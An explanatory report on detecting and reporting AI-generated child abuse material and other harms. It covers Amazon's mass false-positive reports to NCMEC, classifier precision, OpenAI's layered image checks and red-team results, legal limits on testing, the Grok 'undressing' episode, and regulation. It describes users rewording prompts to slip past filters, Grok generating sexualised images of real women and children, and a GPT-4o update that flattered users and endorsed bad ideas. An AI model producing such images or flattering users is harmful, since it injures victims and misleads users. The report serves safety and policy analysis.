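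After the story broke, Amazon had people review the matches and gave the results in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee (Amazon, 2026). Reviewers confirmed 4,376 matches as CSAM. The other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

A scan that rarely makes a mistake can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Amazon checked billions of items, so it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. But confirmed abuse images were far rarer, at no more than a few per million, so the mistakes outnumbered them by about 250 to one. Neither the letter nor Amazon's public page on child safety gives the threshold or names the algorithm, so outsiders can't tell how loose the matching was.

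Amazon's loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data. A developer loses almost nothing by throwing out a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions, while leaving in a picture of real abuse could do serious harm. In reporting, false matches are the greater concern, because each one takes up the time of people who are looking for children in danger. Amazon used the same threshold for both. It could have thrown out everything the loose scan caught and sent NCMEC only what a person had confirmed.

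Amazon also uses hash matching in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, but people already verify the matches there. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images connected with 3,069 accounts.

Amazon's claim that it lacked the information is harder to accept. In January 2026 the company said that because of how it obtained the data, it didn't have what it needed for an actionable report. By April it had found web addresses for confirmed images, "where available", and sent them to NCMEC, so at least some of the information was obtainable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* also cites NCMEC as saying that an Amazon representative told it the company had intentionally designed its systems not to keep information about the content or any user. If that is right, the information was missing as much because of how Amazon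 designed its systems as because it scraped the data from the web.

### One checkbox for several things

Amazon made about 78% of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and later said that none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image. The public had first heard about the reports in July 2025, when the New York Times compared the total with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet".

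In her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a single checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, ticking the box means the file contains content believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also ticked it when they found old abuse images in training data, when a user typed a request for CSAM, and when a user uploaded a known image as part of a prompt. These reports all looked the same unless the company added an explanation in a separate box.

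NCMEC knew about the problem by February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed its staff, but still published the total without a breakdown. The New York Times added a correction a day after its story, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction was also wrong, because it said the figure covered AI-generated material and attempts to create it. A press release for a Senate bill cited the Times story as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. In early 2026, Grassley wrote to NCMEC about 440,419 reports "related to A.I. cases".

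NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system, which will take several years, but that reports can only be as good as the information companies put in them. "They choose not to give detail," it said of Amazon. NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before. A better form would have let Amazon tick a box for "training data", but Amazon could also have typed those two words into the existing form. Pfefferkorn also noticed that the form had no specific field for the fingerprint that triggered a match, even though the system receives so many reports from hash matching.

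The terminology is still unclear. NCMEC now refers to reports with a "generative AI nexus", and the first question on a list that US senator Ossoff (2026) sent it in June 2026 asked it to define the phrase.

### What NCMEC counted in 2025

NCMEC published its first breakdown in *The Work Never Stops* in March 2026. It put the year's AI-related reports at more than 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon. By August, NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gave the total as more than 400,000, which excludes Amazon's reports.

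| What the report concerned | March 2026 | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, nothing to act on | 1.1 million | Left out |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
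| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but not clear how | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| **Sum of the categories without Amazon** | **about 330,000** | **about 397,000** |
| **Total without Amazon** | **about 400,000** | **more than 400,000** |

The March categories cover only about 330,000 of the roughly 400,000 reports that should remain without Amazon's. The missing 70,000 or so exceed the total for all of 2024. The later version nearly closes the gap by adding some 67,000 reports to the category for unclear cases. It doesn't explain the change, though the most likely explanation is that NCMEC moved the reports it hadn't classified into that category. Either way, about half of the non-Amazon reports now show only that AI was involved somehow.

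The table is also hard to reconcile with what McNulty told Bloomberg in January, that companies other than Amazon had together made just "a handful of reports" about training data. Two months later, NCMEC counted more than 12,000.

The sceptics also went too far. McNulty remarked that other companies' reports came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded from this that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. But even without Amazon, companies filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, well above the 67,000 for all of 2024. NCMEC now says that more than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. That is far fewer than the headlines implied, but still a serious problem. The figure counts reports, not pictures, and many of the reports concern attempts, so it doesn't measure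 how much new material models produced.

A count of the files themselves is more accurate. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked just over 11,000 of these as AI-generated, although the reporting form had included a checkbox for it since October 2023. Amazon made the opposite error and ticked the box for a million files that no model had made.

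### When a match leads nowhere

Amazon had no user to report because its pictures were scraped from the web. Some other AI companies did have users but sent reports with almost as little information. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC initially could not act on over 90% of them because they included so little information about the user. After NCMEC visited xAI's headquarters and eventually complained to its sister company, X Corp., xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Invoke AI, which offers image-generation software, filed 2,838 reports, none with usable location information.

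Companies outside AI also file poor reports. Only 4% of the 111,000 reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location, and TikTok routinely sent NCMEC material that had nothing to do with child exploitation. But AI companies account for four of the twelve firms on NCMEC's list of those whose reports mostly failed to show where an offence took place: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI.

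Detection was the easy part to carry over, because a company can license the software, obtain a list of fingerprints and start finding matches. For a report to be useful, somebody also has to check the match, the company has to keep the file and a record of its origin, and the report has to reach someone who can act on it. Social networks developed these routines over many years, and some still don't do them well. Amazon adopted detection at enormous scale but left out most of the other steps.

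Pressure from Congress has fixed some of this. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned, including Amazon and xAI, had improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the file, its name and its source URL. xAI sends account details and, where relevant, the user's prompt.

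xAI's reports can help the police find a user. Amazon still can't name whoever put a picture on the web, but if its report includes the picture's web address, NCMEC can ask the site's host to remove it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and the material came down in 2.6 days on average.

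## Can classifiers stop harmful content that has never existed before?

A classifier can score a picture that nobody has seen before, which a list of fingerprints can't do. The company chooses the score at which it acts. A lower cut-off raises recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, but it usually lowers precision, because the classifier flags more harmless items too. Platforms have run classifiers on new uploads for years, but a company with an image generator depends on them far more because almost every picture its system makes is new.

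### The checks around an image generator

Developers publish system cards with their models to explain safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes checks before and after a picture is generated. Suppose a user asks for a realistic photograph of a politician taking a bribe. A classifier reads the request, and OpenAI can refuse it before the generator starts. If the request passes, a second model examines the text again, along with any pictures the user supplied, and then inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. If any check finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

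OpenAI also checks uploads for CSAM, comparing them with fingerprints of known material and using a classifier from Thorn to look for new material. Runway, which makes video-generation tools, runs similar checks. According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, people review everything its systems flag, and the company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

The check on the finished picture is close to what TikTok does when it examines a video before the video goes live. The main difference is that OpenAI has also seen the request. A picture of a man handing over an envelope could be an illustration for a crime novel, but a request to make it look like leaked security footage of a named minister reveals its purpose. TikTok has to judge the finished video with little more than a title and description. OpenAI also has more time to check, because people expect to wait for a picture and mind a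 few extra seconds less than they would in a text chat.

According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a check in September that analyzes the uploaded picture and the request together. A school photograph and a request for a picture of someone in underwear might break a rule in combination, even though neither does alone.

Retrying after a refusal is easier with an image generator than on a social media platform, because the user only has to reword a sentence. Someone whose video TikTok rejects has to edit it or make another. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend the user long before the hundredth. Still, a filter that looks nearly perfect on single requests is less effective against someone who keeps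 trying.

OpenAI played down the resemblance to social media in a letter to US senator Jeanne Shaheen, writing that "the tools for addressing abusive content are unique to generative AI developers". In the same letter, it described using Thorn's software to find CSAM in uploads and report it to NCMEC, which is ordinary practice on social networks. OpenAI gave a better example of a tool specific to generative AI when it described filtering sexual material out of training data.

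### How much the checks catch

For the April card, OpenAI generated thousands of pictures from prompts designed to break its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. OpenAI tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before producing a picture.

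| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

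In standard mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 forbidden pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of them, so 27 got past both. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, only about 20 should have got past both, so the higher number suggests that some requests are hard for both.

The filters look much worse in thinking mode, but the final result is almost the same. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a bad request into a safe picture, so far fewer forbidden pictures reached the filters, and those that did were probably less obvious. This shows why a company needs both trained behaviour and filters. Even thinking mode would have produced a forbidden picture in about one of every 15 attempts without filters. In standard mode, which lacked that training, the share of pictures the filters had to stop was three times as large.

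OpenAI's September card breaks down the results by subject. These figures are for one of its two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, again on prompts designed to cause trouble.

| Subject of the prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
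| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system usually produces something acceptable from political and hateful prompts but almost never from sexual ones, where safety depends almost entirely on blocking. Forum AI would take this as a sign that something went wrong earlier, in training. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI doesn't separate requests refused at the start from pictures stopped at the end, and refusing a plainly sexual request is not a failure. Wrongdoing has the highest share of misses, perhaps because a picture that helps with a crime, such as a fake receipt, can look ordinary.

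The differences between versions are small. Across all prompts, the April model showed a forbidden picture 1.64% of the time, against 1.09% and 1.41% for the two new ones, and OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. For sexual content the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, but that may be a drop from four pictures to one, since the percentages fit a set of 193 prompts. The April model had scored 0.9% in its own card five months earlier. The same model's score nearly doubled, so the result must depend heavily on which prompts OpenAI chooses and how it counts.

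Automated grading is another weakness, because if the grader and the filter both misread a harmful picture, the test counts it as safe. The cards also leave out how often the filters refuse harmless requests. Meta publishes its precision and the number of posts it restores on appeal, so outsiders can see roughly how often it is wrong. An illustrator whose innocent request ChatGPT refuses will probably reword it or give up, and the mistake won't appear in any of these figures.

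### OpenAI's classifier for new abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for CSAM that isn't on any hash list. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers it the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. This signal could help investigators, who need to know whether there is a real child to find.

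Few organisations could build this tool, because possessing the examples it must learn from is a crime almost everywhere. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and evaluation. Other organisations can use the classifier for free if OpenAI approves them. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. That condition is sensible given Amazon's million empty reports.

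OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by its users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, its precision would be 10%. The new classifier would flag 520 and still find the 100, which would raise precision to about 19% and cut the number of harmless images reviewers have to look at from 900 to 420. The 10% is only an illustration, but precision nearly doubles whatever the starting figure.

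That comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed. To find out, people would have to review a large sample of images that neither tool flagged, and when abuse is rare, they would look through many harmless images before finding an abusive one.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. At fal, which runs generative models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision for those flags only. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other flags may have been wrong, or the company may have dealt with many of them in some other way.

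The classifier comes with a model card, a public description of how OpenAI built and tested it. According to ROOST, no developer had published one for a CSAM classifier before. The card shows a serious racial gap in detection. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images that labellers had tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image of a Black child as one of a child from another group.

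The cause of the gap isn't clear. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure how people look, and that OpenAI depends on data from third parties. They argue that other classifiers probably have similar gaps that nobody has published, and they praise OpenAI for disclosing this one. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which launched an integration with the classifier the same day, so the praise isn't wholly independent. But it's hard to dispute their main point, that a safety team has to know about a gap before it can look for ways to compensate, such as a lower cut-off or more human review.

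The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, according to ROOST. The model card warns that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set.

### Rare harms among millions of conversations

That warning is needed because of the base rate, which is how common the harm is among everything the classifier examines. Suppose a chatbot company handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them somebody is seriously planning to attack another person. Its classifier catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. The company first tests it on a set of conversations, half of which are harmful.

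| | Test set of 10,000 | One day of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. In real use, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. Amazon's scan of its training data had the same problem. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to find 90 cases. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about nine in a million harmless conversations, down from one in a thousand.

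A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews only the flagged conversations, throws out 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 90% of the real cases. About 100 false alarms and 81 real cases would remain, which a small team could read in a day. But the second check would miss another nine real cases. The calculation is also optimistic, because if the first check wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, the second may well do the same, just as some prompts got past both of OpenAI's image checks.

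What the company does with a flag matters as much as how precise the classifier is. Withholding one harmless answer in a thousand is annoying, but most people can rephrase the question. Calling the police about 10,000 innocent people a day would be intolerable. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* describes a Google tool for CSAM that turns its scores into priorities for review. Used this way, the scores order the review queue, as Meta's rankings do, and a person still makes the decision.

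### Models that read the written rules

Changing a rule used to mean retraining the classifier. Reviewers would label thousands of examples under the new rule, and by the time the classifier had learned from them, abusers might have moved on. In early 2024 Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run Facebook's civic integrity team, described an alternative. The safety team gives a language model the written policy and a piece of content, and asks whether the content breaks the policy. The team can then change a rule by editing the written policy.

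OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from October 2025, works this way with any policy a developer supplies, and it explains its reasoning. OpenAI has since helped other companies' engineers test it for child safety, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), an account of an industry hackathon. In April, OpenAI's own image generator used special-purpose text classifiers for its first check on a request. By September, it too was using language models to check requests against OpenAI's policies.

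The method's main advantage is speed. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess pictures the model had made, such as infographics about dangerous substances, and a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI adapted its biological policy for images and had its safety reasoning model, which inspects finished pictures, apply it to all inputs and outputs. It tested that model on 772 images in this category. OpenAI describes the results as comparable to those of its text checks but doesn't give the figures.

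In the April test, OpenAI's safety reasoning model, which was trained to reason about content policies, caught 87% of forbidden pictures in standard mode and 77% in thinking mode. That is accurate enough to be useful as one of several checks, but not to rely on alone.

A model that reads a policy also can't fix a bad one. A language model might misread a vague instruction as badly as Facebook's moderators in India did, and would make the mistake everywhere at once. Human reviewers at least disagree with each other, which can alert a manager that the rule is unclear.

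Classifiers also struggle with language and context, a complaint Meta's employees made about its AI reviewers. A model that can translate a language may still miss a local insult or a joke that depends on last week's news. Many rules also depend on why something was written, and the same slur can appear in a threat, a court report and a victim's complaint. Users can also try to mislead the model through the text it reviews, for example by falsely claiming that the policy allows their request.

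OpenAI trained a specialised classifier for CSAM instead of relying on a written policy. That makes sense, because the hardest judgement is often whether the person in a picture is 17 or 19, and a written definition can't teach a model to tell the two ages apart.

### Testing a model before release

When a social network plans a new feature, such as live video, its safety team usually holds a launch review. The team tries to imagine how people might abuse the feature and asks for changes before launch. Much of this is guesswork, because the harmful material will come from users who haven't arrived yet.

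AI companies can do better because their own systems produce the material. They can test a system by asking it for harmful content. This is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Facebook could never have tested its future users' uploads this way before launching a product. The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, recommends testing whether a system can generate, alter or describe abusive material or help somebody abuse a child. It suggests repeating the tests when the model or its features change significantly, and using misuse discovered after launch to design the next round.

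In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI, publicly committed to "safety by design" principles for developing, deploying and maintaining generative models, in an effort led by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a policy blueprint, in which it also asked for changes to US law on AI-generated CSAM, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026).

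xAI isn't among the ten. Over 11 days in December 2025 and January 2026, Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them depicting children, according to figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate that the National Association of Attorneys General cites. Thirty-five attorneys general then urged xAI to add safeguards. Tests of what Grok would do with photographs of clothed people should have exposed the problem before its users did. Much of that testing would have been legal with adults who had agreed to it.

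### Why US companies can't fully test for CSAM

US federal law restricts how companies can test their models for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Knowingly producing, distributing or possessing CSAM is a crime, with no exception for research or testing. A company may ask its model for a bioweapons infographic and show the result to an expert, but if it asks for an image of child sexual abuse and the model complies, the company may have committed a serious crime. Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that even companies that genuinely want to improve their models run a legal risk when they try.

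Companies can still test some of the layers. They can send abusive requests to the prompt check with the generator disconnected, so that no picture can result. They can also measure an image classifier on real cases that NCMEC holds, as OpenAI did. But they can't safely test what child sexual abuse material the generator would produce if a request got past the first check, so they have to infer this from indirect tests. For other subjects, OpenAI measured it directly and found that 22% of hostile attempts in standard mode produced a forbidden picture.

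Arkansas's possession law has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would shield companies from prosecution for this kind of testing. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute. It did something similar for computer security in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge researchers who break into systems in good faith to find flaws.

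Any such exception for testing needs tight limits, because offenders would also claim to be testing. Congress could restrict it to companies that register in advance, keep a record of every test and destroy the images afterwards. The industry already handles CSAM when it reviews and reports it, so none of this would be new.

The bills before Congress mostly deal with other problems. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would give limited protection to companies that follow official advice on screening training data, according to Senator Cornyn's office. It would help a company that scraped an illegal image by accident, but it isn't aimed at one that deliberately prompts its own model. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would bring the consequences for obscene AI-generated images of children into line with those for child pornography. It was still pending in the House in August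 2026. The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act would remove the defence that no actual child was involved, which might leave testers slightly more exposed.

The British government proposed a more direct solution in November 2025, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test whether models can produce this material. Outside organisations could then check a developer's claims, which matters because a company has an interest in finding that its own safeguards work.

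A recent American ruling does not solve the legal problem for testers. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children who don't exist. Prosecutors charged him with producing, possessing and distributing the images, and with sending them to a minor. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge alone. The opinion appears in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

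The court reasoned from two older Supreme Court decisions. Stanley v. Georgia (1969) protects the possession of obscene material in one's home. The Supreme Court later allowed states to ban home possession of CSAM, but only because making and circulating it harms real children. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any child.

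Prosecutors argued that offenders could use generated images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes make real cases harder to prove. The Seventh Circuit said that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that a lower court couldn't overrule it. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a decision from before modern image generators, and two of them asked the Supreme Court for new guidance.

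The ruling is narrow even for individuals. In January 2026, a federal court in Florida refused to extend the same protection to a man who had such images on a phone at a diner and in a storage unit, because neither place was his home. A court in Ohio rejected another man's First Amendment challenge, and a jury later convicted him of receiving and possessing AI-generated images, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*.

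A company's test lab isn't a home. A tester also has to produce an image before possessing it, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. Nor can a tester be sure in advance that a generated face won't resemble a real child, and if it does, the stricter laws on child pornography apply.

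## Who reports harm when a conversation is private?

A classifier finds the kinds of harm that a company has set it up to detect. Platforms learn about much of the rest from viewers who come across a post, victims who recognise themselves in it, and expert organisations. Meta uses automated detection, but in 2025 it still removed nearly 13 million scam advertisements only after someone had reported them.

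Regulators still expect platforms to make reporting easy. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns the EU's main law on online platforms. One of the Commission's complaints is that Meta does not give users adequate tools for reporting scam advertisements.

In a private chat, only the user sees the chatbot's answer, and the user often has no reason to report it. A man who gets a chatbot to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph has what he wanted, and the colleague doesn't know the image exists. A teenager in a suicidal crisis may feel that the chatbot is the only one who understands. Someone who asks about a dose and gets a wrong answer with a confident explanation will probably be satisfied, because they don't know the right dose.

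### When Grok posted its pictures in public

xAI's Grok is a useful comparison because people could use it both ways. In its app and on its website, only the user saw the result. But Grok also had an account on the social network X, where anyone could ask it to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, and it published the altered picture as a reply.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, covers what followed. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

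Victims found the pictures under their own posts. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January. Journalists and regulators could see the pictures too, and pressure on X grew quickly.

X first responded officially on 3 January by blaming users and threatening to suspend them, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January, it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next three days. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users, DW reported. It also began blocking users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

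The account then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues found that X's new limits covered this public account but not Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

### How many pictures were there?

The table shows separate counts by three organisations. Its sources are the Times article; The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which gives the sample results from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH); and Computer Weekly's account of a study by the research group AI Forensics.

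| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material examined | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Images of people in "minimal attire" |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
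| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | – |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH used a broader definition that included underwear and swimwear, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure shows how many of the pictures depicted real people without their consent.

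CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in its sample. Given sampling error, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

Outsiders could make these counts only because Grok posted its output publicly. The Times got its totals from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Nobody outside xAI can draw a random sample from the app, so no comparable figure exists for private use. Even public material can be hard to study if the platform resists. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, which covered sexualised images well beyond those made by Grok.

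### Seeing a picture and getting it removed

Public visibility seems to have achieved more than X's reporting system. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images also remained available through a direct link after X removed the posts containing them.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, describes a worse failure in a lawsuit she filed in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok answered strangers' requests by posting pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab. When she reported them, she says, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, X hid the pictures from the person most likely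 to report them again.

Victims of private image generation may learn of the images much later, or never. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over sexual images that circulated online. Abusers had made some of them using a girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. Mullick (2026), in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*, reports that a Wyoming woman alleges Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child.

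This problem will probably grow as the targets change. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual fakes, found that requesters were turning from celebrities to people in their own social circles. A classmate, unlike a celebrity, has no fans or staff who may notice a fake, so she may not find out unless somebody tells her.

### Regulators, and lawsuits in both directions

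British law draws the same line between public and private use. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which covers material that users share with each other. But Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider's main duty is to check the user's age.

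Ofcom was still investigating X in the autumn but had narrowed the investigation to illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, and X fixed this when told. X could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaching its duties on illegal content.

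The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had already filed three of the annual risk reports the law requires and that none mentioned Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of CSAM on its platform as a "low risk item". A company that leaves a product out of its risk assessment is unlikely to have built a good way to report harm from it.

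In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. Neither case has been decided.

xAI has gone to court as well. In July it sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes X's reply to the states, which blames people who were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may describe some users. It doesn't fit the January replies, because people got those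 by typing a few words under a photograph.

### What the EU ban covers

An EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make CSAM.

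The ban applies to any product designed for these purposes. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a further provision, under which a provider also breaks the law if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. This provision matters more for general image generators. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

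The duty to correct reported misuse gives victims' reports legal weight. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as one possible safeguard "notice and action mechanisms", which let people report illegal material to a company and have it dealt with. A provider that ignored such notices would struggle to argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

Many of the January pictures would probably still be legal under this ban. The regulation doesn't cover partly nude pictures of adults that don't reveal intimate parts, so it appears not to ban ordinary bikini edits. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament think Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

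Britain's criminal law now covers private use more directly. Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. But the police still have to find out that the image exists before they can act.

### Report buttons and expert organisations

Most chat products have a button for rating or reporting an answer. These buttons work best when the user didn't want what the chatbot produced, such as sexual content in an ordinary conversation, a slur or a refusal of a harmless request. They don't reveal harm that the user asked for or failed to notice.

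Ratings can even make things worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas. OpenAI later said that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had liked it. The alarm came largely from people who publicly posted screenshots of private conversations.

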